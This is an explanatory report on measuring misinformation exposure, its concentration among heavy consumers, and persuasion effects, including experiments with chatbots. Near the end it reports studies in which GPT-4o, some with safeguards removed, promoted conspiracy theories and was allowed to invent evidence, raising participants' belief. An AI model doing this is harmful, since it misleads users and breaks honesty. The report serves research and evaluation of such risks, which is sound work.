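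The 80% figure for these 2,107 people counts shares. One share can reach thousands of followers or nobody, so the figure doesn't show what percentage of exposures they had or caused. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 5.2% of the voters followed at least one of these "supersharers", who supplied about 24% of the fake news available to their average follower. Among the top tenth of fake-news consumers, 22% followed a supersharer, so the other 78% got their false content from other accounts. Supersharers matter most to an evaluator worried about a model writing content for others to spread, but the percentage of exposures is the relevant figure when the worry is whom a model might persuade.

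### Labels

A stricter definition of fake news gives a much smaller total. Grinberg and colleagues sorted sites into three classes. Sites that published almost nothing but fabricated stories accounted for 0.7% of the political links in people's feeds. Adding sites with a clearly flawed editorial process, and then a class of less certain cases, raised the total to 5.0%. Exposure was concentrated in every class, so the choice of list affected the measured amount of fake news far more than its concentration. Moore and colleagues suspect that different lists also partly explain why two earlier studies of the years 2016 to 2018 disagreed, with one finding a decline in exposure and the other no clear change.

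Any list of websites treats every article on a site as equally trustworthy. To avoid this, Lavigne and colleagues downloaded the text of the news pages their participants had opened, more than 600,000 addresses. They searched by keyword for articles that might concern election fraud, which left about 33,000 for the 2020 period. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify whether each article discussed fraud and whether it contained a statement questioning the claim that fraud was widespread.

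On sites rated untrustworthy, 60% of the views of fraud-related articles in 2020 went to articles that questioned the claim. A study that labelled only websites would have counted all of those views as exposure to misinformation. It would also have missed the 8% of views on trustworthy sites that went to articles that did not question the claim. Because people read far more on trustworthy sites, the published percentages imply that these sites accounted for roughly four in ten views of articles that left the claim unquestioned.

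Article labels also have weaknesses. An article that fails to question a claim may only mention it in passing. The model agreed with human coders on whether an article questioned the claim in 89 of 100 test articles. Even with that level of agreement, a modest number of mistakes could distort the count of views that went to unquestioning articles, because these were only about 15% of the total. Neither kind of label captures how people use an article, so an accurate report used to support a false claim would pass both tests. *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on social media users who use accurate reports from mainstream outlets in this way.

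### Short periods and missing devices

A short observation period makes exposure look more concentrated than it is. If everyone in a population comes across a false article at random about once every ten weeks, fewer than 10% of people see one in any given week. The top 10% then have all of that week's exposure, even though they are no more likely than anyone else to see false articles. Over a year, the average person sees about five, and the top 10% have only 18% of the total.

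The same thing happens when the content is rare, which may help explain why the top 1%'s share rose between the two elections that Lavigne and colleagues studied. About half of their participants saw an article about election fraud in 2020, but fewer than 30% did in 2022.

But chance alone cannot explain the high top shares. Zhou and colleagues observed a full year, and the top 1% still made 65% of visits. Their figure may be somewhat too high because only about 16,000 of the 140,000 panel members were active in all twelve months, and someone who left after a month had little time to accumulate visits. Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting exposures per week of activity, or by requiring a minimum period of activity, as Lavigne and colleagues did when they kept only people active in at least three of five months.

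Tracking software also records nothing that happens inside an app. When someone scrolls through Facebook in a browser, the log records a single visit, whatever was in the feed, because the address stays the same. The biggest gap is in data from phones. Moore and colleagues found that 34% of people visited an untrustworthy site on a computer but only 13% on a phone or tablet, where people do most of their reading in apps. In Lavigne and colleagues' 2020 panel of 1,596 people, 76% provided data from a computer and 31% from a mobile device, but only 118 people provided both.

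These gaps could make the measured top share too high or too low. Someone who sees false videos on a phone every day but shares only laptop data appears to have no exposure. If many ordinary users are like this, measured concentration will be too high. If the people who visit dubious websites also spend hours in private groups on their phones, the measured gap between them and everyone else will be too small.

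### The top 1% of whom?

About 16 people made 80% of the fake-news shares in the 2016 Twitter panel. Roughly 3,800 panel members shared any political link, and about 230 of those shared one from a fake-news source. The 16 people were therefore 0.1% of the panel, 0.4% of those who shared political links and 7% of those who shared fake news. All three percentages are correct, but the first sounds much more alarming than the last.

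The denominator probably also explains why the published Gini coefficient is lower for sharing (0.88) than for exposure (0.96), even though sharing is more concentrated. A Gini coefficient cannot be lower than the fraction of people whose count is zero, and more than 98% of the panel shared no fake news. The 0.88 must therefore describe a smaller group, most likely the people who shared at least one link.

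An evaluation should express the most exposed group as a share of the population its participants come from. About 21% of American adults used Twitter in 2016, according to the survey that Eady and colleagues cite, so the top 1% of Twitter users were about 0.2% of adults. A general sample of 1,000 adults would contain about two of them, compared with about ten in a sample of 1,000 Twitter users.

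### Who the heavy consumers are

The usual description of people who see fake news as older, conservative and very interested in politics is based mostly on evidence that is not about the heaviest consumers. Grinberg and colleagues set aside the top 1% before they analysed who was exposed, so their results on age and politics describe the other 99%. Moore and colleagues counted everyone who had visited at least one untrustworthy site, regardless of how many visits they made. By that measure, 37% of people aged 65 and over were exposed, as were 36% of Donald Trump's supporters and 18% of Joe Biden's.

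There is better evidence that heavy consumers of fake news follow politics and news of every kind. When Grinberg and colleagues ranked people by the number of political links in their feeds, true or false, the top 1% had 12% of all exposures to political links and 74% of exposures to fake news. When they ranked people by exposure to fake news instead, the top 1% had 80% of those exposures, only slightly more. Among the 99% with fewer political links, someone with ten times as many political links as another person had about twenty times as many fake ones, which concentrates fake news among the people who see the most politics.

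Zhou and colleagues similarly found that people who opened more unreliable web pages also read more reliable news, from a wider range of political viewpoints. Individuals also saw more unreliable content in months when their own news reading was more varied. So heavy consumers of unreliable content generally see accurate reporting too. Among Trump supporters who saw any article about election fraud in 2020, 70% saw more articles that questioned the fraud claims than articles that did not.

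Eady and colleagues found that people who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that supersharers of fake news were 58 years old on average, that 59% were women and that 64% were registered Republicans. However, the people who see the most fake news may differ from those who spread it.

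Some of the most extreme accounts may not represent a person reading. Grinberg and colleagues thought that many of the extreme accounts in their study were partly automated. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues later checked supersharers for automation in three ways and found little. At most 7% were bots, and the rest seemed to retweet persistently by hand. Nobody did the same check on the heaviest consumers of 2016, so software could have inflated some of their feeds.

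It is much less clear whether the same individuals stay heavy consumers. Older people and conservatives were more exposed than others in 2016, 2020 and 2024, but those surveys compare groups, and a group's average can stay high while its heaviest consumers change. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and report how many of one year's top 1% are still in the top 1% the next year. Lavigne and colleagues may have some of the data needed, since most participants in their 2022 survey had also taken part in 2020.

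Whether the same people are the most exposed each year affects both recruitment and the estimate of harm. If the top 1% is stable, the same few people keep accumulating exposure. If it were made up of entirely different people each year, the exposure would be spread across 10% of the population over ten years, and last year's browsing log wouldn't help researchers find this year's heavy consumers.

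### Other countries

Every top share above comes from the United States. The largest recent European measurement covers France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals* reports that fact-checking organisations assessed about 2.6 million posts with 24 billion views across six platforms. On TikTok, about 20% of what users saw on subjects such as health, climate change and migration contained misleading or false information.

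That is much higher than the American figures, but the two are not comparable. The European researchers looked only at subjects that attract misinformation, and they judged individual posts. They also counted views without linking them to people. A thousand views could come from a thousand people or from one, so the results do not show whether exposure is concentrated.

None of these studies covers Africa, Asia or Latin America. An evaluator there would also face the problem that browser logs and reconstructed feeds can't capture messages on private apps such as WhatsApp.

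### Chatbots

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much false content people receive from chatbots, or how unevenly it is spread. Among the browsing studies, Dahlke's talk comes closest. In Bruns's account, visits to problematic websites with AI-generated content were still rare in 2024 but had become more common since 2020. This finding covers articles written by a model, not conversations with one.

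In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that emotionally charged conversations with ChatGPT were rare and concentrated among a small group of users. This suggests that a few people relate to chatbots very differently from everyone else, but it does not show that they receive more false information.

Figures on total use would give a starting point. Suppose the most active 1% of users receive 15% of all replies. If every reply is equally likely to be false, they also receive 15% of the false ones. If their replies were false twice as often as other users', perhaps because they ask about fringe subjects or have very long conversations, they would receive 26% of the false replies. On Twitter, the people who saw the most political content also had the highest proportion of fake news, but this was because of the accounts they followed, so the pattern may not carry over to chatbots.

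Researchers could measure this directly by following the same steps as before, using conversations instead of browsing records. Browsing records show that someone opened a chatbot's website but not what replies they received, and most providers keep their conversation logs private. Researchers could ask a random sample of users to donate their full histories, instead of relying on conversations that people send in because something went wrong. They would also have to combine the accounts of anyone who uses several chatbots and decide what counts as one exposure. If someone receives the same false claim in forty replies within one conversation, researchers could count that as forty exposures or as one, and the choice could greatly change the share of exposures attributed to the most exposed users.

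Until someone measures this, evaluators have no good basis for applying the 80% figure from Twitter to chatbots, or for assuming that exposure is even. They can check whether their decision would change if the top share were 5% rather than 80%, as in the earlier example of a developer's threshold.

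## Decide which content counts and whether heavy consumers carry the harm

The share of misinformation that the heaviest consumers see depends on which content researchers count. Budak and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Yet in early 2021, more than a fifth of Facebook's American users saw an accurate but misleading *Chicago Tribune* headline about a doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. Evaluators may conclude that a small fringe matters most if they test only fabricated stories, but that the general public does if they also test accurate but misleading ones.

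Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator has to choose which kinds of model output to test and whose responses to measure. Misinformation researchers disagree about both. They define misinformation differently, and they dispute whether it changes people or mostly attracts those who already agree with it.

### Rare under one definition, common under another

Budak and colleagues argue that exposure to false and extreme content is low, that a small fringe receives most of it, and that these people go looking for it. As evidence of low exposure, they cite findings that untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Fake-news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet when researchers included television. Large absolute numbers can make exposure seem high. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before that election,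 but they were 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

Ullrich Ecker and six co-authors disagree with people who conclude from such figures that misinformation is negligible. *Why misinformation must not be ignored* argues that it is not negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions, and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour. One of the six, the psychologist Sander van der Linden, debated the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier on a podcast, recorded in Borel and Rothschild (2024), *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* Neither man disputed that fake news in the narrow sense, fabricated stories made to look like journalism, is 1% to 5% of the news people consume. But van der Linden put misleading health content at perhaps 20% to 30% of what people see in their feeds.

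These figures are compatible because they count different content and divide it by different totals. David Rothschild, one of Budak's co-authors, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* that the two camps were talking past each other. Van der Linden suspects that people encounter much more misinformation than has been measured, because nobody adds up what a person sees across every platform, on television and in conversation. Adding sources would raise the number of false items per person but could lower their share of all content, as including television does.

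A low share doesn't by itself mean little harm. Someone who sees 100 items a day sees 36,500 a year, so if 0.1% are false, that person sees about 36 false items a year. How much harm those items do depends on the effect of each one. Budak and colleagues expect small effects because media messages may need sustained repetition to have even a fleeting influence, and because competing messages weaken them. This argument is reasonable for political attitudes but less convincing for a decision someone makes once, such as whether to accept a vaccine next week.

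The broad definition has its own problem because people rarely agree on what is misleading. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Jennifer Allen and David Rand acknowledge that researchers who go beyond plain falsehoods are more open to charges of bias. They suggest using experiments to identify misleading content by its effect on relevant beliefs, instead of relying on someone's judgement of the text.

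### The demand argument

The demand argument is that people who see a lot of misinformation went looking for it because of attitudes they already had, and that those attitudes, rather than the misinformation, explain how they behave.

There is good evidence for the first two steps for fringe content. Budak and colleagues cite a study of YouTube which found that only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to extremist channels, and that people who watched those channels were more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand. After the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites and their total consumption of fringe content did not measurably change. The Parler result shows that removing one supplier does little to reduce consumption when others are available, but not whether the content affected the people who consumed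 it. The first step looks doubtful for the *Tribune* headline, since a fifth of Facebook's American users are unlikely to have all been looking for reasons to refuse a vaccine.

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, defend the third step. They accept that misinformation shapes which false beliefs people hold, such as that vaccines cause autism, but they don't think this shows that misinformation causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, distrust and polarisation make people willing to accept misinformation and also cause the behaviour that others blame on it. In the podcast, Mercier added that advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytising all have very small effects, so he sees no reason to expect larger ones from misinformation. That comparison may not extend to chatbots, since conversations in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved ratings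 by 9 to 14 points, at least at first.

Mercier and van der Linden tested the argument on Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which falsely linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Mercier said vaccination in the United States did not fall when the media covered the paper heavily, while van der Linden said it fell sharply in the United Kingdom. The programme's fact-checkers confirmed a fall in the UK and a rise in claims of vaccine injury in the US. Mercier argues that people have always found vaccination unnatural and want reasons to refuse it. But a dislike that has always existed can't explain why vaccination fell after 1998. Trust in doctors may have been falling anyway, but the UK case is still hard to reconcile with the view that misinformation is only a symptom.

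Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that the influence runs both ways. Distrust makes people receptive to false claims, which can then deepen the distrust, so an estimate of the total effect has to include indirect effects. This seems right, but it is harder to test than either simpler view, because an experiment with a single exposure will miss an effect that works by gradually reducing trust.

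For an evaluator, the useful question is how differently the same people would think and act without the model. In the vaccine experiments described below, randomly assigning people to read a false story changed what they said they intended to do, so prior attitudes don't explain everything. The effect on real-world behaviour is less certain, and van der Linden and colleagues still list it among the significant open questions in their consensus statement.

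### Adding up the harm from 13,206 links

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Allen and Rand, with the sociologist Duncan Watts, tried to measure the harm from both kinds of content. They defined a story's impact as its persuasive effect combined with its exposure. This is much like the earlier formula for harm, but summed over stories instead of people.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes how researchers first measured persuasive effects. They showed 8,603 Americans from an online survey platform either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing it, participants reported how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine. A single false story lowered that intention by 1.5 percentage points on average, though some stories had much larger effects than others.

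A second experiment, with 10,122 people, used 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted each headline was, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted the effect on intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but falsity made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the suggestion of harm. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site also made no significant difference.

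The researchers could not run an experiment on every vaccine story on Facebook. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that they used crowd ratings and language-processing software to extend the results for 130 headlines to 13,206 links. These were all the links about the vaccine that people had shared publicly more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021. Facebook supplied the number of users who had viewed each link. The rest is multiplication and addition:

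impact per user = sum over all links of (views × predicted effect per view) / number of users

Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States. They viewed links that fact-checkers had flagged 8.7 million times, or 0.037 times per user. These views made up 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. If each view lowered intentions by the 1.5 points found in the first experiment, the average user's intentions would fall by about 0.056 points, close to the 0.05 points that the researchers calculated link by link.

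Vaccine-sceptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged had an impact of 2.28 points per user, 46 times that of flagged stories, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Each view of an unflagged story did less damage than a view of a flagged one, but people viewed unflagged stories hundreds of millions of times. The *Tribune* headline alone had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

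The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have had the vaccine if nobody on Facebook had seen the sceptical stories. This is lower than 2.28% of 233 million, which is 5.3 million, presumably because the estimate allows for people who don't act on their intentions.

### How much of the result to trust

The calculation assumes that effects measured in a survey carry over to Facebook. Survey participants are paid to look at a headline and answer questions right afterwards. Facebook users scroll past, see other stories and forget. The figures of 2.28 points and 3 million people could be far too high.

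The comparison between the two kinds of content is safer. If every effect were a tenth as large in real life, both totals would fall to a tenth and the ratio would still be 46. The ratio could shrink if sceptical stories had less effect with repetition, because people saw many more of the unflagged ones. But even if the *Tribune* headline were the only unflagged story with any effect, it would still have done more damage than all the flagged links combined, provided that one view of it had more than about 16% of the effect of viewing a flagged story.

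The exact ratio depends heavily on labels, however. It compares flagged stories with unflagged ones, and unflagged stories can be false too, since fact-checkers can't check everything. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, about 138 million, or 16 times as many as the flagged links. If each of those views had done as much damage as a view of a flagged story, low-credibility sites would account for about 0.8 of the total 2.33 points, and the rest of the content would have had only about twice their impact. This is an extreme assumption, because many articles on those sites would not have suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Even under this assumption, most of the harm would have come from other sites, so that claim is much safer than the claim of "46 times".

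VaccineNation attributes the low exposure to flagged stories partly to Facebook ranking them lower in people's feeds. The study therefore can't show that fabricated stories would do little harm on a platform that didn't restrict them, and it gives AI developers no reason to stop blocking them.

The data also covered only links. Videos, photographs and plain text posts may have contained a different mix of true and false claims. The total is therefore probably an underestimate, but the ratio could be too high or too low.

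A story can lower vaccination intentions without misleading anyone. An accurate report of a side effect should make some people hesitate. The *Tribune* headline was fairly clearly misleading, but other stories in the sceptical category may have been sound journalism. The method cannot distinguish misleading stories from sound ones because it measures what people intend to do, not whether their beliefs are correct.

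### What a test of heavy consumers alone would miss

An evaluation limited to heavy consumers would miss nearly all the harm from a story like the *Tribune*'s. The most exposed 1% of Facebook's American users are about 2.3 million people. Even if they all saw the headline, they would be only 4% of its audience. So a general sample is the right one for measuring such a story's effect.

Heavy consumers might be much easier to persuade, but that could not make the total impact of flagged stories larger than that of unflagged ones. Even if all 8.7 million views of flagged links came from heavy consumers, each view would have had to lower a person's intention to get vaccinated by about 61 percentage points to match the impact of the unflagged stories. A headline is unlikely to have that large an effect, especially on people who had already decided against the vaccine.

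The study does not show that heavy consumers are unimportant, though. Facebook counted how many users viewed each link, not how many links each user viewed, so some people may have seen dozens of sceptical stories while most saw one or two. Internal Facebook research gives some reason to suspect this. Slashdot's *Facebook Studies the Spread of 'Vaccine Hesitancy'* quotes a press report that the company divided its users into 638 segments and found that ten of them contained half of all vaccine-hesitant content. In the worst segment, 111 users had contributed half of that segment's content. Much of the vaccine-hesitant content broke no rules. The figures describe where the content was and who posted it, not who read it, but they are a reason not to assume that permitted content spreads evenly.

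Heavy consumers can also harm other people. The vaccine calculation leaves this out because it in effect gives everyone the same consequence weight. Someone who refuses a vaccine may infect others, and refusers who live near each other can sustain an outbreak that the same number of scattered refusers would not. Budak and colleagues also cite worrying evidence that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. The demand argument applies here too, because a person who attacks someone after months on extremist channels might have been violent anyway. An evaluator would need to find out whether the model makes such a person more likely to act, or helps them find others who will.

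Van der Linden favours a broad definition but also sees reasons to study small groups. In the podcast, he argued that misleading one vulnerable subgroup may be enough to undermine a close election. An evaluator who accepts the broad definition may therefore still need a special sample, chosen for vulnerability rather than browsing history.

### Politicians and television

Budak and colleagues think false claims also reach people beyond the fringe. They say that politicians and journalists often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than those falsehoods reach directly online, and that television is still the main way Americans get their news. Allen and Rand make the same point about Donald Trump's false statements in televised debates, which tens of millions of people watched. They add that social media companies often exempt politicians from fact-checking.

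The published top shares come from browsing logs and reconstructed feeds, none of which include television. If a false claim has a million exposures online, 80% of them among the top 1% of people, and a televised speech adds four million spread evenly across the population, the top 1%'s share of the total falls to 17%. The heaviest consumers in a browsing study can therefore account for only a small share of a claim's total exposures.

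Politicians and journalists also use language models. If a speechwriter takes a false statistic from a chatbot and a candidate repeats it on television, the people at risk are the viewers, so an evaluator should test the statistic on a general sample.

A true story can also mislead. Allen said in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) that the most popular Facebook story in the run-up to the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them votes for Trump. The story was true, but its headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. A chatbot that summarised the article in one sentence could easily leave out the number too.

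### What each position would have an evaluator test

If Budak and colleagues are right, an evaluator should start with people who already consume a lot of false or extreme content, and test what the model gives them when they ask for it. Belief may be the wrong thing to measure, since many of them already believe the false claims. The evaluator would learn more by checking whether these people become more willing to act, whether they come back for more, and whether the model directs them to extremist groups. The evaluator should report results for the most exposed people as well as the average.

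To test Altay and Mercier's argument, the evaluator should compare the model with the material people would otherwise have found, not with a chat about travel. People who want to read that vaccines are dangerous can already find it with a search engine. If the model and that material have the same effect, the model adds nothing for people who are already looking. The evaluator should also test people who were not looking, because demand would not easily explain any effect on them. Where possible, the evaluator should measure something people do, such as booking a vaccination, because the dispute is mainly about behaviour.

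Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that misinformation can erode shared standards of truth as well as mislead people about particular facts, so they would want evaluators to consider a wider range of content and outcomes. A participant might reject everything a model says about a vaccine and still become less willing to trust any source. A belief rating would miss this effect, so the evaluator should also ask how much participants trust accurate sources, and ask again some weeks later.

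Allen, Watts and Rand's method would start with a representative sample of the model's replies in ordinary use. Researchers would test some of the replies in experiments, predict the effects of the others, and weight each effect by how many people receive a similar reply. MIT Sloan notes that the method could be used for any outcome, such as brand attitudes or political polarisation. Weighting is the difficult part for chatbots, because only the provider knows how often each kind of reply occurs.

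Each of these tests should include output that is accurate but misleading. A developer who checks replies only for false statements would pass a model that mentions every death after vaccination but never says how many people had the vaccine. An evaluator can test whether a model misleads people this way by randomly assigning them to one of three conversations about an imaginary vaccine that kills one person in a million. The model gives the full facts in the first, argues against the vaccine using only true statements in the second, and may also invent things in the third. Afterwards, everyone estimates how many people in a million the vaccine kills, and then receives the full facts.

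If the average answers are 5, 200 and 250, the selective but true conversation has misled people almost as badly as the invented one, although a fact-checker would find no error in it. Comparing the answers with the true figure also avoids the weakness in the vaccine study, because an honest warning would bring people's estimates closer to the truth.

How often the model produces each kind of reply still matters. If one reply in 50 about vaccines is misleading but true and one in 5,000 contains a made-up claim, the misleading but true replies will do more total harm unless each made-up claim does at least 100 times as much damage.

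## Find out whether heavy consumers are easier to persuade

If heavy consumers are easier to persuade than other people, the covariance between exposure and effect is positive, and the average effect understates the risk. If they are harder to persuade, the covariance is negative, and the average effect overstates the risk.

Experiments on political messages suggest that most groups of people respond by roughly similar amounts. Experiments with chatbots have found broadly the same, although people who trust AI seem easier to persuade. None of these experiments sorted participants by how much false content they see in ordinary life, so nobody knows whether heavy consumers are easier or harder to persuade. The answer may also differ from claim to claim.

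### Different opinions, similar shifts

Coppock (2021) makes the main case for similar effects in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book based on many randomised experiments with Americans. Coppock argues that people who disagree about a policy still respond to an argument about it in the same direction and by about the same amount, so the average opinions of opposing groups move in parallel. The shifts are small, typically around five percentage points, and between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days.

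The strong form of the hypothesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock accepts is false. The weak form is that information doesn't push some people in the opposite direction, a reaction known as backlash. None of the book's experiments found backlash. Without it, the average in the earlier example of a million people could be at most about five times too high.

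In one of the experiments, Coppock and two colleagues randomly assigned some people to read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, then asked everyone to rate the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 people from an online labour market, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it moved Republicans by 0.52 and Democrats by 0.29. Coppock counts both results as parallel because both parties moved towards the article's position, even though the effect on Republicans was about twice as large.

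But the Republicans in the online group moved twice as far as the Democrats, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Such a gap matters much more when a few people see most of the misinformation than when the question is whether political opponents can persuade each other. In the example of a million people, if heavy consumers moved twice as far as everyone else, the exposure-weighted effect would be about 1.8 times the average effect.

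Advertising experiments are consistent with the book. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people and found small effects whichever party the viewer supported.

Corrections also seem to work across groups. In January 2021, Lavigne and colleagues randomly assigned half of a nationally representative sample to read a shortened Associated Press article that debunked five of Donald Trump's claims about election fraud. Everyone then rated the accuracy of four true and four false statements about the election on a four-point scale. The article lowered belief in the false statements by 0.20 points and raised belief in the true ones by 0.12. It helped people tell true statements from false ones at every level of partisanship, approval of Trump, trust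 in authoritative sources and conspiratorial thinking.

The team also compared people by their exposure to accurate coverage, and the article worked whether or not they had already seen reports questioning the fraud claims. Comparing people instead by their exposure to articles that left the claims unquestioned would come much closer to estimating the covariance, although the panel contained few heavy consumers.

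In a discussion that Coppock (2023) published as *Conversation Among Critics*, five political scientists praised the book but asked how far its findings extend. James Druckman said the book leaves open whether effects vary with the dose or with people's ability and motivation to think about a message. John Sides said that survey experiments force people to consume information, and that public opinion outside these experiments often doesn't move in parallel.

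Sides and Eunji Kim also asked how many real political messages come without group cues, meaning signs of which side supports a position. Coppock sets these cues aside because they can move the two parties in opposite directions. A chatbot that presents a claim as something the authorities are hiding may be giving a group cue. That framing could attract people who distrust institutions and put off everyone else, so the findings on arguments without group cues may not apply.

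### Room to move

Heavy consumers may already believe what the model tells them, which is the simplest reason to expect smaller effects on them. Suppose a model presents evidence that doubles the odds each reader gives a claim. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely moves from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, a rise of 17 points. Someone at 90% moves from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, or 95%, a rise of only 5 points. Someone at 5% also rises by about 5 points.

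All three people gave the evidence the same weight, yet the undecided person moved more than three times as far as the others. A smaller shift among believers is therefore weak evidence that they resist persuasion. Coppock similarly notes that groups' underlying attitudes can shift equally even when their answers on a survey scale shift by different amounts.

A small rise in confidence near the top of the scale can still be dangerous. If someone acts on a belief only when almost certain of it, a rise from 90% to 95% could do more damage than a rise from 50% to 67%. This is another reason to measure believers' willingness to act.

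How much room people have to be persuaded depends on the claim. Less than a week after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it. Even people who had been certain about other conspiracy theories for years could not have had an opinion on this one before the attack. An evaluator can separate the effect of prior belief from other differences by testing one false claim that heavy consumers already know well and one that is new to everybody. If heavy consumers change their beliefs less than other people on the familiar claim and more on the new one, the covariance is negative for the first and positive for the second.

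How easily people are persuaded also depends on the type of message. *Fighting fire with fire* tested "prebunks", warnings that people read before they encounter misleading claims, by measuring belief in a plausible conspiracy theory about climate change. A standard prebunk had a detectable effect only on people with low or moderate belief in conspiracies generally, and not on people who deny climate change. A version with a conspiratorial framing worked at every level of conspiracy belief. Someone who tested only the standard version might have concluded that the deniers couldn't be persuaded. A chatbot can change its approach during a conversation, so an evaluator shouldn't infer from one failed script that a group is safe.

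### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

Believers start with high belief ratings, so their ratings can fall a long way when a model argues against their belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. The remaining participants each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which either rebutted their evidence or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated.

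The rebuttals lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. The effect in the first study had not faded two months later.

The most committed believers were still persuaded, though by less than others. The effect was 5.8 points among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world, and 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) among the top tenth for general belief in conspiracies. The second group is the closest the study has to heavy consumers, although the researchers measured what its members believed, not what they saw. Its estimate is little more than half the average for the first study, but the overall test for a link between general conspiracy belief and the size of the effect was not significant, so the true difference could be small.

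Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* later announced that the journal *Science* was evaluating corrections to the study, because the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and the conversations still reduce belief by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, but the subgroup figures above deserve less confidence because they come from the original analysis.

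Debunking conversations with a language model also work on theories only a few days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with people who held conspiratorial views about the 2024 attack on Trump or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, a debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. It also did better than a list of the known facts. The researchers found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

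In the Kirk experiment, people who started with firmer beliefs moved further, with belief falling about 3 points more for someone who started 20 points higher. The Trump experiment found no such pattern. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that the method works even on beliefs with deep ties to prejudice.

These results are good evidence that conspiracy believers respond to arguments, but much weaker evidence about whether a misleading model would move them further than other people. A conversation that lowers someone's belief from 80 to 65 could have lowered it by up to 80 points, whereas one that reinforces the same belief can raise it by at most 20. The covariance could easily have a different sign for corrections than for false claims, even among the same people.

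### Talking the unsure into conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To compare persuasion for and against the theories fairly, the researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, the middle of the scale. They randomly assigned these people to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the studies, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The median conversation took between five and ten minutes.

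The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all of its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when it promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it debunked the theory, a difference in size that could be due to chance. In the second study, standard GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily, and belief rose by 11.9 points after promotion and fell by 12.9 points after debunking. In exploratory analyses, promoting one theory also raised belief in others that the chatbot had not discussed. A conversation about a theory someone already accepts might therefore still do harm by making other theories seem more likely.

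Large shifts were more common in the debunking group, where 16% of people in the first study moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promotion group. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs more completely. The scale may explain part of the gap. Participants started at 55 on average, which left 55 points to fall and 45 to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could have risen by 40.

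Corrections reversed the increase in belief. After the promotional conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

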